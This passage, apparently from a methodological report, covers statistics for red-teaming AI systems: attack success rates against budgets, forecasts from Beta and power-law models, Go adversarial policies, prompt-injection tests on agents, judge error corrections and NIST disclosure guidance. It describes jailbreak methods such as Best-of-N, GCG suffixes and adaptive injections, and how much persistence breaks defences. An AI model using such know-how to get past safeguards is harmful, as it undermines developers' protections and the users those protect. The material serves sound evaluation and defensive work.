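**The curve is still rising at the last point.** In the comparison of 11 attacks by He and colleagues, Best-of-N gained 19 percentage points between 30 and 100 target calls, while ReNeLLM gained 1.6 and was close to its ceiling. The figure for Best-of-N at 100 calls therefore mostly reflects where the test stopped. If a tester can't continue, the report should give the gain over the last doubling of the budget to show readers that the attack was still improving.

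A report should state what the attacker knew about the defence and what they changed because of it. If they changed nothing, the result shows how the defence copes with existing attacks. That can matter in practice, since many real attackers will use existing tools, but it doesn't support a claim about someone determined to break this particular system. In the duplicate-attack study, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents retrained with the researchers' own method, which rewarded new techniques. But attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the same 40 vulnerable tasks.

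**The attack's settings come from another target.** Nasr and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models need extensive tuning, and settings that suit one model may waste most of the budget on the next. The tester should tune the attack on the actual target, using goals left out of the final test, and count the tuning calls in the discovery budget. When that isn't possible, the report should name the model used to develop the attack, as Anthropic's did.

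## Sampling error and estimates for budgets that were not run

A tester measures a win rate or an ASR on a limited number of games or goals, so the result will differ somewhat from the true rate. For rates near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of trials, which gives 14 points for 50 trials, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, which is hardest to do at the largest budgets, where each trial takes longest.

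### Intervals for a win rate

A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the attacker wins $w$ of $n$ independent games, the ends of the 95% interval are the rates $L$ and $U$ for which

$$P(X \ge w \mid L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le w \mid U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of wins in $n$ games. At the rate $L$, a result as good as the attacker's would be a 1-in-40 stroke of luck, and at $U$ a result as bad would be equally unlucky. The interval is reliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where simpler formulas fail. Both Go studies use it.

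| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

The intervals at 1 million and 10 million visits overlap widely. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so calculating the difference directly is a better test. The win rate fell by 10 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 26 points to a rise of about 6, so these two results alone do not show a decline. Both are clearly below the result at 4,096 visits. A tester would need about 275 games at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 82% to 72%, and KataGo takes over an hour per move at 10 million visits.

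Small samples also inflate results when a tester uses them to pick the best attacker. If 20 versions of an attacker all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 50 games, the best of them will score about 63% on average. Wang and colleagues tracked their attackers' progress with 50 games per saved version, but played over 1,000 games with the version whose results they reported. Estimating the chosen version's win rate from new games removes the bias from picking the highest scorer.

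In tests of language models, the number of distinct requests usually limits precision more than the number of responses. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 78%. If the 159 requests are a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 84%, and more attempts per request would not narrow it much. The paper's own error bars come from reshuffling the recorded attempts on the same requests, so they reflect chance variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

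### When the attacker never succeeds

If an attacker fails in all of $n$ independent trials, its true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. FAR.AI used this approximation, called the rule of three, in its estimate of jailbreak prices. At a success rate of $p$, the chance of no success is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. The upper limit on the passing attacker's win rate is therefore 0.3% after 1,000 straight losses to the defended KataGo, while the limit for the cyclic attacker is 6% after 50 losses to a later network. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of about $3.7/n$, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

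A perfect record also leaves the true win rate uncertain. To place KataGo on the human rating scale, Wang and colleagues started from the program ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human player and gave it a lead of 400 Elo points. As they acknowledge, 20 wins only support a rate of 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 277 points.

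The rule also requires independent trials, and repeats of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. In the commissioned test of Claude Code, the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. This puts the average success rate over those 72 scenarios below about 0.4%. But readers usually want to know about scenarios that were not in the test. If an injection either always works or never works in a given scenario, ten runs of that scenario provide no more information than one. The test then contains only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

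The truth may lie between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, and each scenario has $m$ runs, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 720 runs are worth 131, for a bound of about 2.3%. A test without any successes contains no information about $\rho$, so 4% is the safer figure to quote. Adding scenarios would lower it, while adding repeats would not.

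### Why unequal difficulty breaks the simple formula

Testers often want to estimate the ASR at a larger budget than they could run. The formula for independent attempts overestimates it if goals differ in difficulty and the formula is applied to their average success rate. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average is 1%, for which the formula predicts that 90 attempts per goal will succeed on 60% of the goals. The true figure is 42%, and the ASR cannot exceed 50% at any budget, because half the goals are impossible.

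Using the average rate always overestimates the ASR if attempts on the same goal are independent, because extra attempts on an easy goal mostly repeat a success. Applying the formula to each goal separately, using the success rate measured on that goal, tends to underestimate it. For example, a goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of yielding no successes in 100 attempts. The tester would then record its rate as zero, even though 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success.

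The formula for random subsets of stored responses, which Zhang and colleagues used in their tests of SAGE, has neither problem, but it cannot estimate results for budgets larger than the number of responses stored. For larger budgets, a tester needs some assumption about how difficulty varies among the goals, including those that no attack has yet achieved.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' success rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a shape set by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have success rates very close to zero. For a large number of attempts $N$, the model gives

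$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of goals still unbroken shrinks as a power of $N$, so each doubling of attempts multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, a doubling halves the unbroken share. With $\alpha = 0.15$, it removes only a tenth.

This explains why the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes had a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.16, and random changes to the letters of a request had 0.37. The fitted distributions imply average success rates for a single attempt of about 27% for the suffixes and 15% for the random changes. The random changes overtook the suffixes at 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

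To fit the model, the tester makes $n$ attempts at each goal and counts the successes. Software then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. A goal with no successes counts as evidence of a low rate instead of proof that the rate is zero. The version that worked best in most of the tests also uses the ASR measured at $n$ attempts as a starting point:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

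Suppose an attack with $\alpha = 0.37$ has broken 75% of the goals after 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining 25% by 0.43, which leaves 11% unbroken, for an ASR@1,000 of 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 159 goals. They drew 10,000 responses per goal to establish the true ASR@1,000, then forecast it from 100 responses per goal. The forecasts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats each goal's measured rate as exact. The worst forecast was off by 6 points. The average somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the true ASR was above 97% in half of the combinations, so large errors were unlikely there. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, still far below the simpler method's 17.

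Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer. The Beta distribution fitted poorly in some cases. It passed the paper's statistical checks in nine combinations, and the others tended to have too many goals that were almost always or almost never achieved. The basic model implies that every goal is eventually achieved. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of goals can never be achieved and the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. From 100 attempts, however, it is hard to distinguish an impossible goal from one that is achieved once in 10,000 attempts.

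A tester with a fixed number of calls will usually estimate $\alpha$ better by testing more goals than by making more attempts at each goal. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the best choice was about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals. Fitting the model to only 40 of the study's 159 goals raised the average forecast error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

### Budget@τ

Feng and colleagues also turn the forecast around to ask how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR, $\tau$. They call the answer Budget@$\tau$ and estimate it as

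$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

From 200 attempts per goal, they predicted that three attacks would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured figures were 484, 320 and 223. Stating results this way is useful because developers can see how much effort it takes to produce a given level of failure. It also includes the hardest goals, unlike the median number of attempts to the first success, which Zhang and colleagues calculate only over goals where an attack succeeded at least once.

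These checks covered targets at most 2.4 times the measured budget, and the estimate becomes very unstable further out when $\alpha$ is small. The suffix attack had reached 75.2% after 1,000 attempts. Under the formula, Budget@95% is about 22 million attempts with $\alpha = 0.16$ and about 44 million with $\alpha = 0.15$. If more than 5% of the goals are unbreakable, no budget is enough. The paper's remark that a small $\alpha$ means risk grows quickly with attempts contradicts its own formula, in which a small $\alpha$ means slow growth.

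### Power laws over attempts

The original Best-of-N work had used a similar curve without deriving it from a distribution of difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

When the ASR is close to 100%, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so this curve and the Beta model give nearly the same forecast. At lower ASRs, their forecasts from the same data can differ. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

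Some of the measured curves flattened at large budgets because attacks stopped once an automatic judge reported a success and were not resumed when people later reclassified some of those successes as failures. A curve fitted to such data would suggest a ceiling on the success rate that may not exist.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds. Doubling the attempts breaks 7% of the remaining goals at an exponent of 0.1 and 75% at an exponent of 2. His model assumes that the logarithm of a goal's success rate roughly follows a bell curve, which allows fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution does. A rising exponent would also explain why both earlier methods tended to forecast too low, although unbreakable goals would push forecasts too high.

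Biroli fitted his statistical model to at most 100 random variations of each of 400 requests and checked its forecasts up to 10,000 variations. On two small Qwen models, his estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and after that his was more accurate. His method also predicted results for requests left out of the fit. All the tests used small open-weight models, and most of the attacks added random noise inside the tested model, which requires access to its weights.

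His results also show how a finite set of goals can distort the end of a curve. Once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on every goal but the hardest, the curve depends on that goal alone and starts to follow the formula for independent attempts. Biroli thinks this explains an apparent switch to exponential growth that other researchers had reported. On the smaller Qwen model, the switch came at about 100 attempts under a lenient judge. Extending the curve from there would predict results for only the hardest goal.

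An accurate forecast of what a judge will flag can still be a poor forecast of harm. Biroli's method extrapolated well under both the lenient judge and a stricter one. But when people checked the responses flagged on that model, they found only 14% of the lenient judge's flagged responses harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask a different question. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, while users will send millions, and the most dangerous of those may be far worse than anything in the test. The researchers therefore forecast the success rate of the worst prompt among $n$ different ones. They measure the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest.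 If they plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, the points should lie near a straight line, which they extend to larger $n$. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) = C n^{-c}$$

This has the same form as the Best-of-N curve, but here $n$ counts different prompts instead of repeated attempts at one goal.

Researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts would produce a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the scores. Because the forecast is fitted to only the ten highest scores, it is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. It also assumes that later prompts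 come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

| Work | Forecast quantity | Measured budget | Forecast budget | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Share of goals broken | 1,000 attempts per goal | 7,200 or 10,000 attempts | 4.6 points |
| Feng and colleagues | Share of goals broken | 100 attempts per goal | 1,000 attempts | 1.7 points |
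| Biroli | Share of goals unbroken | 100 attempts per goal | Up to 10,000 attempts | A factor of 1.2 |
| Jones and colleagues | Success rate of the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | Within a factor of ten in 72% of cases |

Readers can't use the error column to rank the methods, because the methods forecast different quantities over different distances. An error of a factor of ten would be useless for an ASR of 50%, but it may be small enough for a developer to judge whether a failure will happen once a year or every day.

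### Extrapolating over search

Go ratings rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of visits, and Wang and colleagues found lines of similar shape for KataGo networks of different strengths. Their figure of about 148 points per doubling comes from extending the line for an older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits. The slope varies, however, and they estimate that going from 8 to 512 playouts adds about 1,437 points for a later network, or 240 per doubling. Extending that steeper line to 80,000 visits would probably overestimate the program's strength.

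More importantly, these slopes come from games between ordinary programs and do not predict results against an adversarial policy. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to the cyclic attacker, which corresponds to a deficit of about 620 points. Reaching 10 million visits takes about 11 more doublings. At 148 points per doubling, KataGo would have gained over 1,600 points and lost only about one game in 400, but it lost 36 of 50. That result implies a gain of about 40 points per doubling against this attacker. The 1,024 search threads used at the highest setting may have weakened KataGo somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

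### Attack training can stall or jump

Forecasts over training compute are even less reliable. The atari-adversary of Tseng and colleagues won over 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training. It learned to exploit its target sooner than the original cyclic attacker did. By 1,401 GPU-days, however, its win rate against 4,096 visits had levelled off at 4%, lower than a tester might have expected from its early success. The original attacker started slowly and then improved sharply.

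The original attacker gradually began to lose by smaller margins before its win rate against 4,096 visits rose sharply. Testers who track only wins would miss this kind of warning, although a shrinking margin does not guarantee that wins will follow.

A stall can make the target look stronger than it is. In the nine rounds of defensive training, the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively badly against their own targets. The last attacker, a9, beat all of those targets, so a developer who relied on the earlier results might have overestimated their robustness. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck on strategies that small changes could not improve. Further training can also make an attack worse against a target it no longer trains against. As Wang and colleagues' passing attacker specialised in the latest KataGo network, its win rate against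 an older one fell from over 90% to about 22%.

### What to report with an extrapolated figure

A report should mark any extrapolated figure as a forecast and give the range of budgets measured. It should also name the fitted model and list its parameters and any data points left out of the fit. For an ASR, readers need the total number of goals and the number not yet achieved at the largest measured budget, since the forecast is mostly about those.

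The tester should then check the forecast at a larger budget that was not used in the fit. For example, a tester with 159 goals could fit the model to 100 attempts at each, then continue to 1,000 attempts on 40 goals chosen at random. That takes at most 36,000 further target calls, compared with 143,100 for the whole set. The check's own sampling error can reach about 15 points with 40 goals, so it will reveal only large errors in the model.

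An interval around the forecast does not replace this check. Feng and colleagues' simplest interval reflects only the uncertainty in $\alpha$, so it can be narrow even when the Beta distribution is the wrong shape. A successful check also supports the forecast only up to the budget tested. The Beta model's forecasts were accurate at ten times the measured budget in Feng and colleagues' tests, but its errors were much larger when Biroli used it to forecast at a hundred times.

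## Comparing results from studies with different budgets

Two studies rarely attack the same target with the same budget and the same judge, so a difference between their published percentages may not show which system is safer or which attack is better. A reader can work through five checks before drawing a conclusion from that difference.

1. Do both figures answer the same question? The share of goals broken within 100 tries and the share of single responses that fail are different quantities.
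2. Did both studies attack the same version of the target, with the same settings and safeguards?
3. Do the budgets overlap, so that both studies have a result for at least one budget?
4. If the studies use different units, is there enough information to convert them? Converting visits to FLOPs, for example, requires the compute per network evaluation.
5. Did the same judge score both sets of responses, and is it equally accurate on both?

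If the answer to the first question is no, the results can't be compared. Problems with the other four can sometimes be fixed by converting units, judging stored responses again or rerunning one of the attacks. If all five answers are yes, only sampling error is left to check.

Two attacks can sometimes be compared even when their budgets differ. More attempts can't lower an attack's ASR@k, so an attack that does better with fewer attempts would also do better with an equal number. In He and colleagues' comparison of 11 attacks, ReNeLLM broke 83.8% of goals within 5 target calls, while TAP broke 71.6% within 100, so ReNeLLM made better use of its target calls. If ReNeLLM had needed the larger budget to reach the higher rate, we couldn't tell from these results which attack used its calls better.

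### The same quantity, measured validly

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the reasoning behind these checks. They argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability, and that claims about safety are about how those probabilities compare, not how the estimates do. Two ASRs can therefore be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. They call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity.

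The paper's analogy is a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one, the figures don't show which treatment is better, because they cover different periods. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't make the two comparable.

Three things define what a jailbreak test measures: what counts as success, which goals the tester draws from, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. Changing the number of attempts changes the conditions, and therefore what is measured, so the earlier figures for Generation Exploitation (392 responses per goal) and GCG (one response) can't be compared. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during optimisation and counting a goal as broken if any of them works.

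Studies that aim to measure the same quantity can still measure it badly. One study reported ASRs above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests that OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Using the same judge for both targets is not enough either. The developers of another attack noticed that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. If a tester knows the judge's error rates on each model, the true rate for single responses is

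$$\frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{c - f}$$

where $c$ is the share of real failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless responses it flags. For the two models in the earlier example, with measured ASRs of 60% and 46%, the formula gives 50% for both. It requires a sample of responses from each model that people have labelled by hand.

### Two attacks on Go programs

Two results may not be comparable even when both state the search budget. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move. From their results graph, Wang and colleagues read a win rate of 65% at that setting and 90% against AlphaZero without search. Timbers and colleagues state in the text only that the attacker's results reached around 90%. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker won 95.7% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

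Both figures are win rates for an attacker trained against one target, so they pass the first check, but they fail the second because the targets are different programs. The attackers' budgets are also hard to compare. Timbers and colleagues used about 128 TPUs (Google's AI processors) to play training games and 4 to update the network, but a chip count can't be converted into GPU-days without the length of the run.

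It would still be useful to know whether KataGo was the stronger player. The AlphaZero copy is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They compared it with two weaker programs, GnuGo and Pachi, whose ranks among human players are known. Matches between programs show how far AlphaZero is ahead of each weaker program, and human ranks show how far a leading European professional, rated 2,979 Elo, is ahead of the same program. Adjusting the professional's rating by the difference between the two leads gives an estimate of AlphaZero's rating.

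| Anchor | AlphaZero's lead, Elo | Professional's lead, Elo | AlphaZero's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 2,099 | About 1,904 | 3,174 |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 1,868 | About 1,034 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 1,230 | About 790 | 3,419 |

The best human player was rated 3,845 at the time, so AlphaZero at 800 simulations could be almost as strong as that player or only among the top 300. A player at the upper estimate should score about 97.5% against one at the lower estimate.

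The calculation assumes that ratings carry over from one set of opponents to another. If they did, every anchor would give the same answer. But Pachi with 10,000 simulations rates 231 points above GnuGo in matches between programs and about 870 points above it by human rank. This 639-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the lowest and highest estimates. The leads are also too large to measure directly, since a player 2,099 points ahead should lose only about one game in 177,000.

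The third anchor is Lee Sedol, a top professional who lost four of five games to an early version of AlphaGo in 2016. A chain of matches between later versions puts the AlphaZero copy about 31 points above him. But the chain uses the early AlphaGo's rating at one second per move, whereas each side had two hours plus overtime in the match against Lee. If AlphaGo was weaker at one second, the estimate overstates AlphaZero's lead over him.

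### Why KataGo's rating is more secure

The claim that KataGo is superhuman depends on a similar chain of estimates. The program ELF OpenGo is assumed to be 400 points stronger than the best human, which gives it a rating of 4,245. A later version was about 150 points stronger, and the original KataGo was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues therefore rate the original KataGo at 4,395 with 80,000 visits. They estimate that the network they attacked is 1,657 points weaker than this without search, at 2,738, and that 512 playouts add 1,762 points, raising it to 4,500.

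Some links in this chain are weak too. Using the 277-point lead that ELF OpenGo's record supports would lower the final rating to 4,377, which is still more than 500 points above the best human. An error as large as the 639-point disagreement over AlphaZero would still leave KataGo at 3,861, slightly above the best human, and KataGo had eight times as much search in the standard match. The method is no more precise, but the margin is large enough for the conclusion to hold.

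A separate check on the lower end of the chain comes from a public Go server, where a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked among players in or near the European top 100. This fits the estimate that it plays like a weak professional.

Even with exact ratings for both programs, the two win rates would not be comparable, because a stronger player can be easier to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. The version that was 207 Elo points stronger in direct play lost roughly 40% of games to its attacker, while the weaker version lost 20% to its own. The win rate also depended on how the attacker was trained, rising to around 90% when it trained against gradually increasing amounts of search.

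The two studies support the conclusion that Wang and colleagues found an exploitable weakness at a higher level of play. They do not show that KataGo is more exploitable than AlphaZero or that one attack method is better. Someone could compare the methods by giving both equal training compute and running them against KataGo, which is public.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's chess matches were ordinary contests rather than adversarial tests, but they raised the same problem of comparing two systems whose budgets have no common unit. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing a game. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,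 2018), reported a new match under different conditions.

| Setting | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's processors | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72 and 0 | 155, 839 and 6 |

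According to chess24, critics of the first match said that Stockfish had too little hash memory, an unusual number of cores and an unsuitable time limit. Hash memory stores positions that the program has already examined, so it doesn't have to search them again. The time limit was a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and use it on hard ones. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* adds that in the rematch Stockfish could also consult tables of solved endgames.

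AlphaZero won both matches, but its score fell from 64% to 57.5%, counting draws as half a point, which reduced its lead from about 100 Elo points to 52. ChessBase called the second result roughly the same and gave it as +104 Elo, which does not match the published wins and losses. A fall of 6.5 percentage points is larger than chance would normally produce with this many games. Stockfish's better conditions may explain the drop, but AlphaZero had also been retrained, so the two matches can't show how much any single setting mattered.

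The choice of openings also affects the result. In the preprint, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games from the normal starting position, but it lost 24 of 1,200 games in extra matches that began from 12 common human openings. The 2018 paper also reports matches that began from the opening positions of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of prepared openings. AlphaZero won all of these matches clearly.

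The hardware was harder to equalise. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero was built for them. Counting positions doesn't help, because AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero used far more computation on each one. Silver and colleagues dealt with this by reducing AlphaZero's time but not Stockfish's. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. In shogi (Japanese chess), it won 46% of games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

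These handicap tests are useful when budgets can't be converted exactly. Even if AlphaZero's machine was five times as powerful as Stockfish's, that would not explain AlphaZero's win with a tenth of the time. The match does not account for training, in which AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games over about nine hours. A tester comparing two attacks can similarly cut the leading attack's budget until its lead disappears. The size of the cut shows how wrong the conversion would have to be to change the ranking.

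Championships avoid much of this by fixing the conditions in advance. The 2018 match used 44 cores, the standard for the TCEC championship, which also sets the opening positions. Many of these positions favour one side, which produces more decisive games. The 2017 computer shogi championship started from the normal position and allowed 10 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Volunteer rating lists have to combine games from many home computers, so they commonly give slower machines more time, scaled to a reference processor. This works well for programs that run on the same kind of processor, but it doesn't establish how much CPU time should equal an hour on a graphics processor or a TPU.

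### Original budgets or equal budgets

Researchers who test many jailbreaks together have to decide whether each attack keeps the budget its developers gave it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original budgets. Its system uses AI agents to turn published papers into working attacks, and it reproduced 30 attacks, 8 of them without any code from the original developers. The system first ran each attack with the paper's own settings to see whether it could reproduce the published ASR.

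On average, the reproduced ASR was only 0.26 percentage points above the published one, because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high. The system also makes an extra repair attempt when an attack falls more than 10 points short of the published ASR, but not when it overshoots, which pushes the average up.

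Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, but left each attack at its default settings. They call the results "apples-to-apples comparisons". That is fair when comparing one attack across the ten models, provided the judge is equally accurate on each. It is less accurate when comparing the 30 attacks on one model, because some send a single prompt while others generate many and keep the best. A developer can learn which published attack is most dangerous at its default settings, but not whether that attack has a better method or just makes more attempts.

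Giving attacks equal budgets makes it possible to compare the methods, but it can also change the attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks to five responses each, the attacks' ranking reversed, but one attack had also been reduced from five search streams to one. Attacks that use the same number of responses can also differ in compute. GCG, for example, uses compute for its optimisation steps.

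| Design | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | Whether a published result can be reproduced, and which models resist that attack | Whether the leading attack has a better method or a larger budget |
| Equal target responses | Which attack makes the best use of that number of responses | How the attacks compare at their usual settings or with equal compute |
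| A budget curve for each attack | Both of the above, within the measured range and for the chosen unit | Results at larger budgets or in units nobody recorded |

Software can make the third design easier. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox that records queries, time and FLOPs for every attack, and counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling responses to it. Readers can then compare the same runs under several definitions of the budget.

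The toolbox also revealed that some existing versions of GCG spend part of their search on token sequences that no typed text can produce, a problem that no budget figure would show. Fixing this and other token-handling errors raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same algorithm, model weights and requests. Two studies that both report "GCG, 500 steps" may therefore have run attacks of different strength, so the second check should cover the attack's code as well as the target's settings.

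The choice of judge can affect results more than any of this. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, a language-model judge rated a persuasion attack successful in 79 of 150 cases, more than any of the other seven attacks. A trained classifier found only 10 successes. The two judges may define success differently, so the gap alone doesn't show which is wrong. To compare judges fairly, a tester has to give them the same stored responses.

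### When no comparison is possible

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code, so readers sometimes can't tell what a reported rate measures. If one paper reports 80% and another 60%, and the first might be the best of 50 tries, readers can't rank the two results. They also can't rank them if the higher rate comes from the larger budget and neither study reports a curve of success rate against budget.

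Results may also not be comparable if nobody has measured the judge's error rates. Without those rates for each model, a reader can't tell from a 10-point gap which of two models is safer, because judge errors alone produced a larger gap in the earlier example. An 80-point gap would be much harder to explain by judge errors. Comparison is harder still if a closed model's provider has changed or withdrawn it since the first study, because nobody can then rerun the attack on the same target.

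In these cases, a report should give both results with their budgets and say that they can't be ranked. Each result can still show that a weakness exists, since one confirmed success is enough for that. If the original testers kept every response, others may be able to apply one judge to both sets or recalculate the ASR at a smaller number of attempts. Summary percentages don't allow this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough.

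## What disclosure standards require and what developers publish

Readers can reanalyse a test only if the tester published enough about it. Official guidance does little to ensure this for adversarial tests, because most of it covers capability tests, which measure how well a model does a task when nobody is trying to make it fail. Researchers have made more specific proposals about attack budgets, but testers don't have to follow them.

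### NIST's draft guide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. NIST's news page showed no final version in early December 2026. The newest draft open for comment there was about uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

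The budgets covered in AI 800-2 are those of the system under test. The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety standards for AI agents, praises the draft's treatment of limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and of the conditions for ending an open-ended task, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns that more reasoning effort can inflate performance. A tester who followed this advice would describe the target's budget well but would still have to decide what to report about the attacker's.

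The draft's benchmarks for agents include AgentDojo, whose fixed injections had rarely worked against two defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke with adaptive attacks. A tester could therefore report exact settings and careful uncertainty intervals, as the draft asks, for an attack too weak to show whether a defence works.

Advice on capability tests doesn't always carry over directly to adversarial tests, as the number of trials shows. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists "Number of trials per test item" as a scoring setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That makes sense for an average, since running a task 200 times gives a more precise estimate of the same success rate than running it once. But if the tester counts scenarios with at least one success, extra trials raise the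 result.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of AI agents, and they want reports to include the variation between runs. This would show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails on different ones each time. In an attack test, the difference determines how much an attacker gains by trying again. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed. If the attack always works in the same tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the ASR stays at 10% for any number of attempts. If it has a 10% chance of working in every scenario, the ASR reaches 65% after ten independent attempts.

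### International guidance, the EU code and conference checklists
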